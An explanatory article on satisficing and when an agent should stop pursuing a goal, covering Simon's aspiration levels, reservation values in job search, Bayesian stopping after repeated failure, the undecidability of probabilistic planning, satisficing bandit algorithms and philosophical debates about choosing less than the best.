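# Unachievable Goals and Satisficing: When an Agent Should Stop

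## What it means to stop short of a goal

An agent, in the broad sense common to economics, philosophy and computer science, is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Agents often stop pursuing a goal before they have everything they wanted, either because the result they have is good enough or because the goal turns out to be out of reach. Stopping at "good enough" is called *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice" that the American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced in 1956. Giving up on an unreachable goal has no single name, and the work on it has no single founder and is scattered across mathematics, logic, psychology and, more recently, research on AI systems.

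An agent can stop searching because it has found something good enough or because it has decided that its goal cannot be achieved. Suppose a woman wants a flat of at least 60 square metres for no more than €900 a month. If she takes a flat of 61 square metres with an ugly kitchen, she has decided that it is good enough and stops looking for better ones, though they may exist. If she calls off the search after three months and stays where she is, she has decided that the flat she wants cannot be had. She can make the first decision by seeing that flat and knowing her own standard, but the second requires knowing something about all the flats she has not seen, and she learns rather little about those from a failed viewing.

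In practice people confuse the two. After three months she may sign for 52 square metres and call it good enough, when in fact she has stopped believing she can find 60.

### Goals with no clean finish

An *infeasible goal* is one that no course of action open to the agent can reach. If the city has no flat of 60 square metres at €900, her goal is infeasible however diligently she searches. It is also infeasible if the only such flat belongs to an owner who lets only to relatives, because she can't rent it. Catching a train that has already left is infeasible too. Evidence about the world that further effort will not succeed, such as a timetable or a long run of failed viewings, justifies stopping.

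An *unconfirmable goal* is one that an agent can reach but can never be certain of having reached. Someone who sets out to remove every misprint from a long manuscript may well have succeeded by the end of the second reading. If a third reading turns up nothing, success is more likely but not proven. The proofreader stops because the remaining doubt is small enough to accept, given the labour of another reading and the harm that one surviving misprint would do. Evidence that the goal is impossible is not relevant to this decision, since the proofreader may already have reached it.

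An *endless goal* has no completed state, because a better result is always possible. Learning to play the piano well is an example. The pianist can hear how good she is and can still get better, so she can't cite proof of failure or doubt about her progress as a reason to stop. Her reason has to come from a standard she sets herself, such as playing well enough to accompany the school choir, or from the other things she could do with the time.

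A small change of wording can move a goal from one of these kinds to another. "A flat of 60 square metres at €900" is either infeasible or a goal she can clearly complete. "The best flat in the city at €900" is unconfirmable. She might already live in it, but she can't know because she has not seen the others and new ones come up every week. Looking for "one that will do" has a clear finish that looking for the best among unseen options lacks, and Simon's theory of choice makes use of this difference.

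### What choosing the best requires

The rational agent of standard economic theory is a *maximiser*, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own measure. Where that measure is how much each outcome is worth to the agent, economists speak of *expected utility*. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In symbols, an option P with possible outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the expected utility

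V(P) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ),

where u(x) is the value of outcome x to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry uses the example of a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If value is simply money, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. A bet with the same prizes and a two-thirds chance of losing is worth nothing, so the maximiser prefers the even bet.

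The calculation is easy once the numbers are known. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) wrote that the agent must first know all the alternatives, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how it values those consequences now and will value them later, and have one consistent measure for comparing them, however different they are. The flat-hunter meets none of these conditions. She does not know what will come on the market next week, cannot tell from a viewing how loud the neighbours are, and has no common measure for comparing a balcony with a shorter journey to work.

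Simon started from that missing rate of exchange. In 1934–35 he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, but they continually quarrelled over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. Going by his economics books, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody could measure what either kind of spending produced. The two men also had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a grey city, and the other as a place where children played together under adult guidance.

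Two decades later, Simon (1955) wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that he knew of no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform the calculations of the classical theory, or that they could. He was more cautious about his own alternative. He based it on what he called casual empiricism, meaning everyday familiarity with how people choose, and did not claim that everyone uses it all the time.

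### Simon's procedure

Simon's main simplification is to have the agent use only two values, 1 for satisfactory outcomes and 0 for unsatisfactory ones, instead of a number for every outcome. The boundary between them is the *aspiration level*, a term he took from the psychology of Kurt Lewin and others. The search then works as follows.

1. The agent sets an aspiration level.
2. It takes the next option as it arrives and finds out enough to see what that option might lead to.
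3. If all the possible outcomes are satisfactory, it chooses the option and ends the search.
4. If not, it goes on to the next option. When satisfactory options prove hard to find, the aspiration level falls; when they prove easy to find, it rises for later choices.

Such an agent is a *satisficer*: it accepts the first option, or any option, that meets a set standard. Besides its two-valued scale, Simon's agent has a *stopping rule*, which determines from what the agent has seen so far whether it should continue or stop. The scale alone would not make it a satisficer, because a maximiser could use the same scale and still check every option to find the one most likely to score 1.

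Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 or more as acceptable. If prices are rated only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, $16,000 and $25,000 get the same rating, though the seller would rather have $25,000. Simon replied that offers for a house often come one at a time, and the seller must answer each before he hears the next, so he may never get to choose between the two prices. He also replied that if additional money matters less and less to the seller beyond a certain point, a scale with two values may be a fair approximation to his real preferences. The second reply is weaker than the first for a house, because the $9,000 difference was a lot of money in 1955, but it is adequate for choices where the surplus hardly matters.

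Accepting a good enough option can save an enormous amount of effort. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each side. A player looking for any clearly won position, rather than the best one, can ignore nearly all of them. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Similarly, a player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move would also force mate.

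The procedure also removes the need for a single measure of value. The flat-hunter can set separate standards for size, rent and the journey to work, and accept any flat that meets all of them. She never has to decide how much extra rent a shorter journey is worth. Simon compared this with linear programming, a mathematical method for planning under limits such as a fixed workforce or supply of steel. A feasible plan respects all the limits, and the optimal plan is the best of the feasible ones. A minimum yield can be treated as another limit, and a planner who meets it need not ask whether a better plan exists. In his Nobel lecture, Simon described a related method, replacing an abstract goal with tangible subgoals whose achievement people can observe, which also lets the agent tell when it has finished.

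The 1955 paper is about the limits of the agent. Its sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), is about the world in which the agent searches, which Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, ranks among the most important factors in Simon's theory. Collins, in *Simon's Models of My Life*, reproduces a passage from Simon's autobiography that sums up the argument. An organism makes its way through a maze of possible paths, in an uncertain environment, with several needs that share no common measure. Fairly simple rules of choice can keep it alive, because to survive it only has to meet its needs, not meet them as well as possible. Simon read natural selection in the same way: survivors have to be fitter than the competitors that lose out, but they can be far from the fittest organisms possible. How much an agent loses by accepting a modest standard therefore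 depends on its surroundings. For example, an animal that takes the first adequate meal loses little where food is plentiful.

### When nothing meets the standard

Simon acknowledged that his procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. The falling aspiration level is his main remedy. Suppose the flat-hunter holds the rent at €900 and lowers her minimum size by 5 square metres after every four failed viewings. Her search might go like this:

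| Viewings | Sizes seen (m²) | Minimum in force (m²) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 48, 52, 44, 57 | 60 | None satisfactory; minimum falls to 55 |
| 5–8 | 51, 46, 53, 49 | 55 | None satisfactory; minimum falls to 50 |
| 9–10 | 47, 54 | 50 | She takes the tenth flat |

She ends up with 54 square metres, having turned down 57 at the fourth viewing. If she had started at 55, she would have taken the larger flat and spared herself six viewings. She would also have got it if she had lowered the minimum after every failure, thanks to the order in which the flats happened to come up. If she had held out for 60, she would still be looking. The outcome depends a good deal on where the minimum starts and how fast it falls, and Simon, who called the principle vague, gave no figure for either. Richard Cyert and James March later built adjustable targets of this kind into their theory of the firm,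 in which a company tries to reach a set level of profit rather than the highest profit possible.

An agent can also keep its standard and widen its search. Simon distinguished the options an agent considers from all those open to it, and after repeated failures the agent can consider more of them. The flat-hunter, for example, might look in the next town. Simon proposed calling an agent more persistent the more it responds to failure by widening its search rather than lowering its standard. He also noticed that people readily widen a search. When he gave students and friends a business problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, at odds they could not compute, many tried to invent safer options rather than keep to those provided.

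Lowering the standard turns an infeasible goal into a feasible one. In Simon's words, failure would "bring satisfactory solutions into existence". This works when someone looking for a flat of 60 square metres can settle for 54. It doesn't help someone who has missed the last train, or a family that cannot live in less than 60 square metres. If the standard cannot be lowered and the wider search also fails, the procedure keeps going. The agent then needs a separate reason to conclude that the goal is unachievable, and Simon's account of satisficing does not provide one.

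### How far satisficing is from optimising

A seller who lowers his standard over time may still be optimising. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out which price a fully informed seller should accept on each day. The seller should take any offer that exceeds what he can expect to get by refusing it and acting optimally from then on. He finds that figure by working backwards from the last day. As an invented example, suppose that a dealer will certainly pay $12,000 on day three, and that the best offer on each of the two days before is equally likely to be $10,000, $14,000 or $18,000. On day two the seller should refuse only the $10,000, since the dealer will pay more. His expected price on reaching day two is therefore (12,000 + 14,000 + 18,000) ÷ 3, or about $14,667. His best acceptance price falls from about $14,667 on day one to $12,000 on day two, so he should refuse $14,000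 on day one but accept it a day later.

From outside, this seller could look just like a satisficer who is growing discouraged, but he needs to know much more. To calculate the optimal price he needs, as Simon noted, virtually complete information about the probabilities of offers on every later day that matters. The ordinary seller, with what Simon called a "more bumbling kind of rationality", starts high, watches what people offer and adjusts until he accepts something, without working out any probabilities. In his Nobel lecture, Simon raised the possibility that in the long run a standard that adapts like this might lead to the same choices as optimising, once the costs of search are counted.

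Simon did not think satisficing was always the better method. A decision-maker can look for a satisfactory answer to a realistic problem, or simplify the problem until the best answer can be computed. Simon had taken the second approach himself when he and three colleagues studied how a factory should balance changes in its output and workforce against the cost of holding stock. They assumed that every cost followed a quadratic curve, which made the best rule easy to compute from only a forecast of average sales. The rule was optimal for the simplified factory but at best satisfactory for the real one.

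In principle, an agent could use the same reasoning to decide how long to persist. If the flat-hunter could measure the worth of a flat and the trouble of one more viewing in the same units, an observer could judge whether she gave up too early or too late. Simon recognized this in 1955, but he held that an agent generally doesn't know how much trouble further search will be and has no fixed weights for comparing the different things it wants.

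## How to calculate when to stop searching or trying

An agent that knows what searching costs and how likely it is to find options of each value can calculate the lowest value it should accept. Economists call this the *reservation value*, or the reservation price or wage when it is in money. The agent then accepts the first option worth at least that much.

### The standard worth holding out for

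*Economics of Information and Job Search* (McCall, 1970) derived the reservation value for an unemployed worker. The worker gets one job offer per period and has to answer it before the next one comes. The offers are independent, and he knows how likely each wage is. Each offer costs him an amount c in travel, lost alternatives and the strain of looking.

Let z be what the worker can expect, after costs, if he refuses the offer in hand and searches as well as possible from then on. He should accept any offer x that is worth at least z. If he continues, he pays c and then gets the better of the next offer and z, so

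z = −c + E[max(x, z)],

where E means the average over all possible offers. Subtracting z from both sides and rearranging gives

c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The left side is the cost of one more offer, and the right side is the average amount by which that offer will exceed z, counting the gain as zero if the offer is below z. The reservation value is the z that makes the two sides equal. Another offer would bring in more than it cost, on average, if z were lower, and less if z were higher.

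Say that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each costs 0.02. The chance that an offer beats z is 1 − z, and an offer that does so beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The equation becomes 0.02 = (1 − z)²/2, so z = 0.8. One offer in five is good enough, and the worker needs five on average. The offer he accepts is worth 0.9 on average, and after paying 0.1 for the search he has 0.8 left, which is z again. Other standards do worse:

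| Standard | Average number of offers | Average value accepted | Average cost of search | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.04 | 0.710 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.20 | 0.750 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

A worker who accepts any job offer above the median loses fairly little, but one who holds out for an offer in the top 1% would have been better off not searching at all.

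This worker never lowers his standard because of bad luck. He knew the odds from the start, so he learns nothing about the twenty-first offer from twenty bad ones in a row. His standard would change only if the odds or the cost changed. If each offer cost 0.08, for example, he should hold out for at least 0.6.

McCall also used the equation to explain why some people do not look for work at all. A person without a job still has things of value, such as benefits and free time. If these are worth 0.9 on the same scale, a search worth 0.8 is not worth starting. Searching would be worthwhile only if the cost per offer fell below 0.005. McCall called people in this position discouraged workers and noted that cheaper search or better training could lead them to look for work again.

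The calculations so far assume that the worker knows the odds. McCall pointed out that a worker who overrates his prospects searches too long. If wages in fact stop at 0.9, a worker who holds out for 0.8 will need nine offers on average to find an acceptable one. If they stop at 0.75, he will never get an acceptable offer, and if he follows the rule he will never stop searching. McCall proposed that the worker revise his estimate of the odds after every offer and recalculate his standard. His standard then falls when offers disappoint, as it does for Simon's satisficer. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of such learning rules, even when the searcher can choose between different kinds of option.

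### Which option to try first

The options in a real search often differ in what it takes to examine them and in how good they are likely to be, so the searcher has to decide where to look next as well as when to stop. Weitzman (1979) solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* for a searcher he called Pandora. She faces closed boxes, each with its own opening fee, delay and odds of containing various rewards. She may open as many as she likes but can keep only one reward.

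Weitzman proved that Pandora can give each box a reservation price without looking at the others. This price is the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She opens boxes in descending order of price and stops when the best reward she has found exceeds the price of every box still closed.

A long shot can be worth trying first when the searcher has something to fall back on. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 0.2 chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the firm should develop omega first, because omega's reservation price is about 58.0 and alpha's is about 55.8.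 If omega succeeds, the firm doesn't have to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, it can still develop alpha. The whole plan is worth 56.3 if the firm starts with omega and 55.9 if it starts with alpha.

For a box that contains either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, Weitzman's formula reduces to z = R − c/p when there is no delay. With a prize of 10, a fee of 0.5 and a success chance of 0.2, z is 7.5. If Pandora has a row of such boxes and nothing better to fall back on, she should keep opening them until one succeeds or the boxes run out. A failure doesn't change the remaining boxes' chances because Weitzman assumed that their contents are independent. He noted that his model leaves out learning from related boxes, and thought that the best strategy could be very complicated with such learning. Someone who tries repeatedly for one goal does learn in this way, since each failure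 is evidence about later attempts, but one simple version of the problem can still be solved exactly.

### When repeated failure should end the attempt

A woman wants to recover a file from a damaged disk. She thinks there is an even chance that the file is still there. If it is, each attempt has a 0.2 chance of recovering it; otherwise every attempt will fail. The file is worth €10 to her, and each attempt costs €0.50.

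Each failure makes it less likely that the file exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the change. All n attempts fail with probability 0.8ⁿ if the file exists, and with certainty if it doesn't. If the file was initially as likely to exist as not, the probability that it exists after n failures is therefore 0.8ⁿ/(0.8ⁿ + 1). Multiplying this by 0.2 and by €10 gives the expected gain from the next attempt.

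| Failures so far | Chance that the file is there | Expected gain from the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | €1.00 |
| 1 | 44.4% | €0.89 |
| 2 | 39.0% | €0.78 |
| 3 | 33.9% | €0.68 |
| 4 | 29.1% | €0.58 |
| 5 | 24.7% | €0.49 |

After five failures the next attempt is worth less than the €0.50 it costs, so she should stop. She doesn't need to look further ahead, because another failure could only make later attempts look worse. The calculation leaves out the €2.50 she has already spent, though people often let such sunk costs influence them.

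She stops while there is still nearly a one-in-four chance that the file exists. Even when a file exists, she has a 33 per cent chance of failing five times, so she will abandon many files she could have recovered. That is bad luck rather than *premature stopping*, which means giving up before the evidence supports it. Her limit also doesn't need to be exact. At the outset, the plan to stop after five failures is worth €1.27 on average, and any limit from three to eight attempts is worth at least about 85 per cent of that. A limit of twenty would lose her €1.29 on average.

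Now let the file be the only key to an account holding €1,000,000. The disk, the odds and the cost of an attempt are the same, but she should now stop after 58 failures. In general, if q is the initial probability that the goal can be reached, p the chance of success per attempt if it can, R the prize and c the cost of an attempt, she should stop after

N = ln[ q/(1 − q) × (pR − c)/c ] ÷ ln[ 1/(1 − p) ]

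failures, rounded up to a whole number. The prize appears inside a logarithm, so the number of attempts grows far more slowly than the stake:

| Prize | Failures before stopping | Chance that the file is there at that point | Money spent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 5 | 24.7% | €2.50 |
| €1,000 | 27 | 0.24% | €13.50 |
| €100,000 | 48 | 0.0022% | €24.00 |
| €1,000,000 | 58 | 0.00024% | €29.00 |

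Each tenfold increase in the prize adds about ten attempts, so even an enormous prize justifies only a modest number. But with a million euros at stake, she is right to continue until the chance that the file exists is about one in 418,000. Even after thirty failures, when the task is almost certainly hopeless, she is right to try again.

The cost of an attempt is also inside the logarithm. As it approaches zero, N grows without bound, and at zero she never stops, because no number of failures brings the probability down to zero. An AI system for which another attempt is nearly free comes close to this case. She also never stops if she starts out certain that the file is there (q = 1), because no failure can change her mind. Even a prior of 99 per cent raises the limit for the €10 file from 5 failures to 26.

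The formula is more sensitive to the chance of success per attempt. If each attempt on a recoverable file has a one-in-fifty chance of success instead of one in five, the limit for a €1,000 prize rises from 27 failures to 182, because it takes many more failures to distinguish a hard goal from an impossible one. The formula also assumes that each attempt has a separate chance of success. If she runs the same program on the same disk again and gets the same result each time, she learns as much from one failure as from fifty.

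### Why no method can recognise every unreachable goal

The woman with the disk comes to think success is unlikely enough to justify stopping, but she never learns that her goal is infeasible. An agent with a full description of its situation can sometimes do better by working out whether any plan would succeed.

AI researchers call the simplest case *classical planning*. The planner knows the starting state and exactly what each action does, and the number of possible states is finite. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) explains why such a planner can prove that a goal is out of reach. A plan never needs to pass through the same state twice, so if no plan with at most as many steps as there are states reaches the goal, no plan does. Five on/off switches have only 32 possible states, but sixty have more than 10¹⁸, so a proof that exists in principle may take far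 too long to find.

Chance makes the problem fundamentally harder. A robot whose actions sometimes fail, and which cannot see their results, can only hold beliefs, such as a 70 per cent chance that the door is open. There are infinitely many possible beliefs even about a single door. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that whether some plan has a probability of success above a given threshold is *undecidable*, which means that no procedure can answer the question correctly in every case and in finite time. The proof adapts a known result about probabilistic automata, simple machines that jump between states at random as they read a string of symbols. If each symbol stands for an action, the string is a plan.

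The difficulty arises only when no good enough plan exists. A planner can check every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on, computing each one's chance of success. It will eventually find a good enough plan if there is one. Otherwise it will search forever, because in general there is no length beyond which it can rule out longer plans.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem solvable. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) describes a version in which the planner is guaranteed, for example, that either some plan succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time or no plan succeeds more than 1 per cent of the time. Even with that guarantee, no general procedure can tell which is true. Chance is not the only cause of this difficulty. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proved a similar result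 for planning about what other agents know, even when actions can change only knowledge, not facts.

The proofs show only that no single procedure works for every problem, so an agent can still recognise particular infeasible goals, such as catching a train that has already left. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks stressed that such results describe the worst case, and *Revelations* (2024) identifies classes of problems with hidden information for which many of these questions become decidable. Small changes to the question can also make it answerable. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) shows that an agent can determine whether it has any chance of reaching the goal. This is no harder than checking whether a road map has a route between two towns. *Quantum POMDPs* (2014) proves that an agent can also determine whether it can reach the goal with certainty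 in a limited number of steps. Most questions that people ask, such as whether a plan has better than even odds, fall between any chance and certainty.

A deadline also changes this. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that see only part of their situation and do not know the exact odds. Whether such an agent can guarantee a total reward above a threshold is undecidable if it has unlimited time. With a fixed number of steps the question is decidable, because there are only finitely many courses of action to distinguish, though answering it may take a great deal of computation. An agent can therefore find out, in principle, whether it can reach its goal in thirty steps, but it may never stop if it resolves to continue until it has proved the goal impossible.

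### What more thinking is worth

Checking plans and working out a reservation value both take time, so an agent has to decide when to stop thinking as well as when to stop searching. *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, sets out a way to do this. It treats a computation as an action like any other, one that takes time and helps only by affecting what the agent does next.

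Suppose someone looking for a flat rates flat A at 10 and flat B at 9. Reading B's lease would take an hour and reveal that B is really worth either 13 or 5, with equal probability. If B is worth 13, she will switch and gain 3. If it is worth 5, she will keep A and gain nothing. Reading the lease is therefore worth 1.5 on average, and she should do it if she values the hour at less than that. If the lease could only move B to 9.8 or 8.2, reading it would be worth nothing, because she would choose A either way.

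To arrive at 1.5, though, she had to judge what the lease might say and how likely each possibility was, which also took thought. She could try to calculate whether that thought was worth the effort, but the new calculation would take effort too, and she could ask the same question about it. This regress has no end, so an agent that insists on justifying every step of its thinking never gets to act.

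Russell and Wefald stop the regress by using estimates that take so little computation that the agent can ignore it. In the simplest version, the agent considers one computation at a time and values it as if it would have to act immediately afterwards. This can make the agent stop too early. Suppose the lease and a survey could each move B up or down by 0.8. Neither alone could lift B above 10, so each has a value of zero under the one-step rule and the flat-hunter stops thinking. But if both turn out well, B is worth 10.6. Reading the lease and then ordering the survey only if the lease is good gains 0.15 on average, so the plan is worthwhile if each check lowers the payoff by 0.05. Looking only one step ahead is therefore generally unsafe when deciding whether to keep thinking, although it was safe for the woman with the disk when deciding whether to try again.

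### Is satisficing only optimising with the costs counted?

Economists have often replied to Simon that a satisficer is a maximiser who takes the cost of search into account. McCall's worker is a good example, because his behaviour is hard to tell apart from a satisficer's.

Simon knew the argument, since he had worked out the optimal price for his house-seller. In his Nobel lecture he objected to George Stigler's theory of search, on which McCall built, because it put search back into the framework of maximising. The decision-maker has to estimate both the cost of search and its return to set them equal, in a situation already too complicated for him to calculate the best choice. The regress strengthens this objection, because finding the best stopping rule is itself a search, and an agent without the time or computing power to find the best option may not have enough to find the best rule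 either.

The economists' claim can also become true by definition. Suppose an observer sees someone accept the first offer above 0.5. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that standard is optimal when each offer costs 0.125. The observer can conclude that search must have cost this person 0.125, and could use the same method to call any standard between 0 and 1 optimal for some cost. The claim is informative about the person only if the observer can measure the cost independently.

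When the cost of searching is known, the two accounts make different predictions. If McCall's worker learns that each offer now costs 0.08 instead of 0.02, he lowers his standard from 0.8 to 0.6 before seeing another offer. Simon's satisficer adjusts his standard only after success or failure, which McCall's worker ignores because he already knows the odds. The accounts differ most when search is free. McCall's equation then gives z = 1, so the worker holds out for the best possible offer and never accepts one, while a satisficer with a standard of 0.8 still accepts the first offer above 0.8.

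The economists are right that accepting the first good enough option can be the best policy, and about how to set the standard when the odds and costs are known. But their argument doesn't show that an agent without that knowledge sets its standard by maximising, and it doesn't cover agents that have no use for more than enough.

### Satisficing while learning the odds

Since about 2015, computer scientists have studied agents of that last kind mathematically, using the *bandit problem*, named after the one-armed bandit, an old name for the slot machine. An agent faces several machines, called arms, whose average payoffs it does not know. It pulls one arm at a time and gets an unpredictable reward from each pull. It can learn about an arm only by pulling it, which may mean passing up a better one.

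*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who tunes an online service by trying one configuration after another. The engineer wants at least 99 per cent of requests to finish on time and doesn't need the best configuration. Similarly, some retailers aim to have their goods in stock 90 to 95 per cent of the time.

Researchers measure how well an agent does by its *regret*, the total amount it has fallen short. For a maximiser, regret counts the distance between each arm it pulls and the best arm. For a satisficer with a target S, it counts only the distance below the target:

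satisficing regret = the sum over all pulls of max(S − r, 0),

where r is the average payoff of the arm pulled. With arms that average 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and a target of 0.6, a pull of the middle arm adds 0.2 to a maximiser's regret but nothing to a satisficer's. A pull of the worst arm adds 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. A satisficer can't make up for a bad pull with a very good one later, just as users whose requests failed on Monday gain nothing from a perfect Tuesday.

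A maximiser has to keep returning to arms that have looked poor, in case one of them is the best, so its regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of pulls. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) shows that a satisficer's expected regret can stay below a fixed limit however long it plays. The advantage is greatest when excellent arms are rare. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) considers an unlimited supply of arms, of which a tiny fraction are the best and a larger fraction are good enough. If one arm in a million is the best and one in twenty is good enough, an agent with little time has almost no chance of finding the best but good reason to look for one that is good enough.

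Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2022), proposed an algorithm for a fixed number of arms. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the agent plays only arms whose average reward so far exceeds the target. When no arm does, it tries them all again. If at least one arm meets the target, the agent's expected satisficing regret stays below a constant. If no arm meets the target, the agent still performs about as well as a good maximiser, with ordinary regret that grows only logarithmically.

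The guarantee is weakest when an arm almost meets the target. The agent needs on the order of 100 pulls to be sure that an arm falls short by 0.1, and on the order of 10,000 if the shortfall is 0.01. When the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as all possible prices for a product, some options fall short by arbitrarily small amounts, so the guarantee becomes worthless.

Feng and colleagues got round this with an algorithm called SELECT, which works in rounds:

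1. The agent runs an ordinary maximising algorithm for a while and picks at random one of the arms that the algorithm played. Since such algorithms come to favour good arms, this is likely to be a good one.
2. It pulls that arm a set number of times to collect evidence.
3. It keeps pulling the arm for as long as a cautious estimate of its payoff, the average so far minus a margin for bad luck, stays at or above the target. When the estimate drops below, the agent starts a new and longer round.

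The margin shrinks as the agent gathers evidence. After 10,000 pulls it is about 0.06, so with a target of 0.60 the agent keeps an arm that has averaged 0.70 and drops one that has averaged 0.64. Dropping a satisfactory arm does little harm, because later rounds are longer and have a smaller margin. Keeping an arm just below the target would do more harm, but the cautious estimate makes that unlikely.

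If some arm beats the target, SELECT's expected satisficing regret stays below a constant that depends on how far the best arm exceeds the target, even with infinitely many arms. Reaching a target just below the best possible payoff is nearly as hard as finding the best arm, so the agent gets the full benefit only by setting its target clearly below the maximum. The guarantee applies only to the average over runs. Feng and colleagues showed that a single run of SELECT can go very badly more often than one would like, and designed a variant, SELECT-LITE, that makes such runs much rarer but has a somewhat larger constant. In simulations, including one on pricing avocados with real sales data, SELECT's satisficing regret levelled off as predicted when the target was attainable.

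Later papers extend the approach to harder settings. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) proves a constant limit on regret for an agent that must pick several arms at once, as a wireless transmitter does when it serves several users. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) covers agents whose pulls use up a limited budget. Most of the constant limits depend on the arms staying the same. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) studies payoffs that change from time to time. The agent usually doesn't know when the changes come. If it did, it could start over after each one, and its regret would depend on the number of changes rather than the length of play.

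When the target is out of reach, SELECT's cautious estimate for any arm eventually falls below it. The agent drops one candidate after another and begins ever longer rounds of maximising. Feng and colleagues proved that the agent's ordinary regret then grows more slowly than the number of pulls, so its average shortfall from the best arm shrinks towards zero. This is a good outcome for the engineer, since a service that cannot reach 99 per cent should at least come as close as it can. But the satisficer has become a maximiser, and it can neither report that the target is unattainable nor stop playing. With a handful of arms, a designer could have the agent report failure once even an optimistic estimate of every arm lies below the target. With an endless supply of unrelated arms, no such test is possible, because the next one might always be good enough.

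## Philosophical arguments about choosing less than the best

Simon's satisficer stops because she doesn't know what other options exist, and McCall's worker stops because looking further costs too much. Neither turns down a better option that is readily available. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, argued that a rational person may turn one down simply because she has enough.

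### Having enough

Slote gives the everyday example of an afternoon snack. An office worker has had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full. Beside her desk is a refrigerator of free chocolate bars and soft drinks, and she knows she would enjoy one. She takes nothing because she is fine as she is. She isn't dieting, too busy or saving her appetite for dinner. Slote thought that many people would often do the same and that doing so is not irrational.

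His claim goes further than Simon's. Simon wrote that a firm with several options above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows about. Similarly, a house-seller who asks a fair price and doesn't try for more will still take the higher of two firm bids. But the office worker refuses a sure gain, and her moderation serves no further end. She therefore differs from the Epicureans, who recommended modest desires as the way to a more pleasant life. She also differs from an ascetic, who leaves herself unsatisfied on purpose.

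A critic can reply that the snack would do her no good at that moment, so she gives up nothing. Slote therefore turned to fairy tales, where more is at stake. A man who is granted one wish asks for enough money to live comfortably for the rest of his life. He admits that he would be better off with more, but keeps to his request when asked if he is sure. Philip Pettit suggested that the man may be afraid of offending whoever grants the wish, or of being corrupted by great wealth. If so, he is still choosing what he thinks is best for himself. Slote agreed that people can have these motives but saw no reason to assume that they always do.

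The argument also depends on what "enough" is measured against. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) accepts Slote's verdict on the snack for values such as pleasure or contentment. A bystander needn't fetch the office worker a chocolate bar either, though he would have to help her if she were miserable. For these values, the paper rejects a comparative standard, which defines "enough" as a large enough share of the best available. If that share were 80 per cent, a contented person would have to keep improving her situation whenever something much better was available.

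### Is there a reason to take the worse option?

In *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), Pettit objected that someone who turns down the better option for one that is good enough has no reason for her choice. Schmidtz made the same point in *Rationality within Reason* (1992) with the example of a seller who receives two offers for her house at once, $200,000 and $210,000. She would be satisfied with either but prefers the larger. She can't justify accepting the smaller by saying it is satisfactory, because the larger is satisfactory too.

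Slote replied that rational people do many things for no reason, such as grabbing one blouse from a row of similar ones. Schmidtz agreed that it can be rational not to spend time choosing a blouse, but denied that this makes it rational to choose a green one over the others. The seller who takes the lower of two offers doesn't even save time, since she already has both in front of her.

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argued that the two sides were partly talking about different things. To exclude mistakes and ignorance, he considered only people who know all their options and how those options rank. Some of them aim at the best but settle for less because of a competing consideration, which Tucker called *motivated submaximization*. A satisficer in his strict sense aims only at a sufficient amount, wants that amount for its own sake, and chooses an option because it provides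 that amount.

Pettit's objection applies if the seller takes the $200,000 because it was all she wanted. It doesn't apply if she takes it because it comes from a young family she likes, since she then has a reason that competes with the price. Tucker found that nearly every published defence of satisficing covers only cases with a competing reason like this. He considered Slote's own defence close to that group, since Slote's moderate person always has some reason to choose the better option and sets that reason aside because she doesn't need more.

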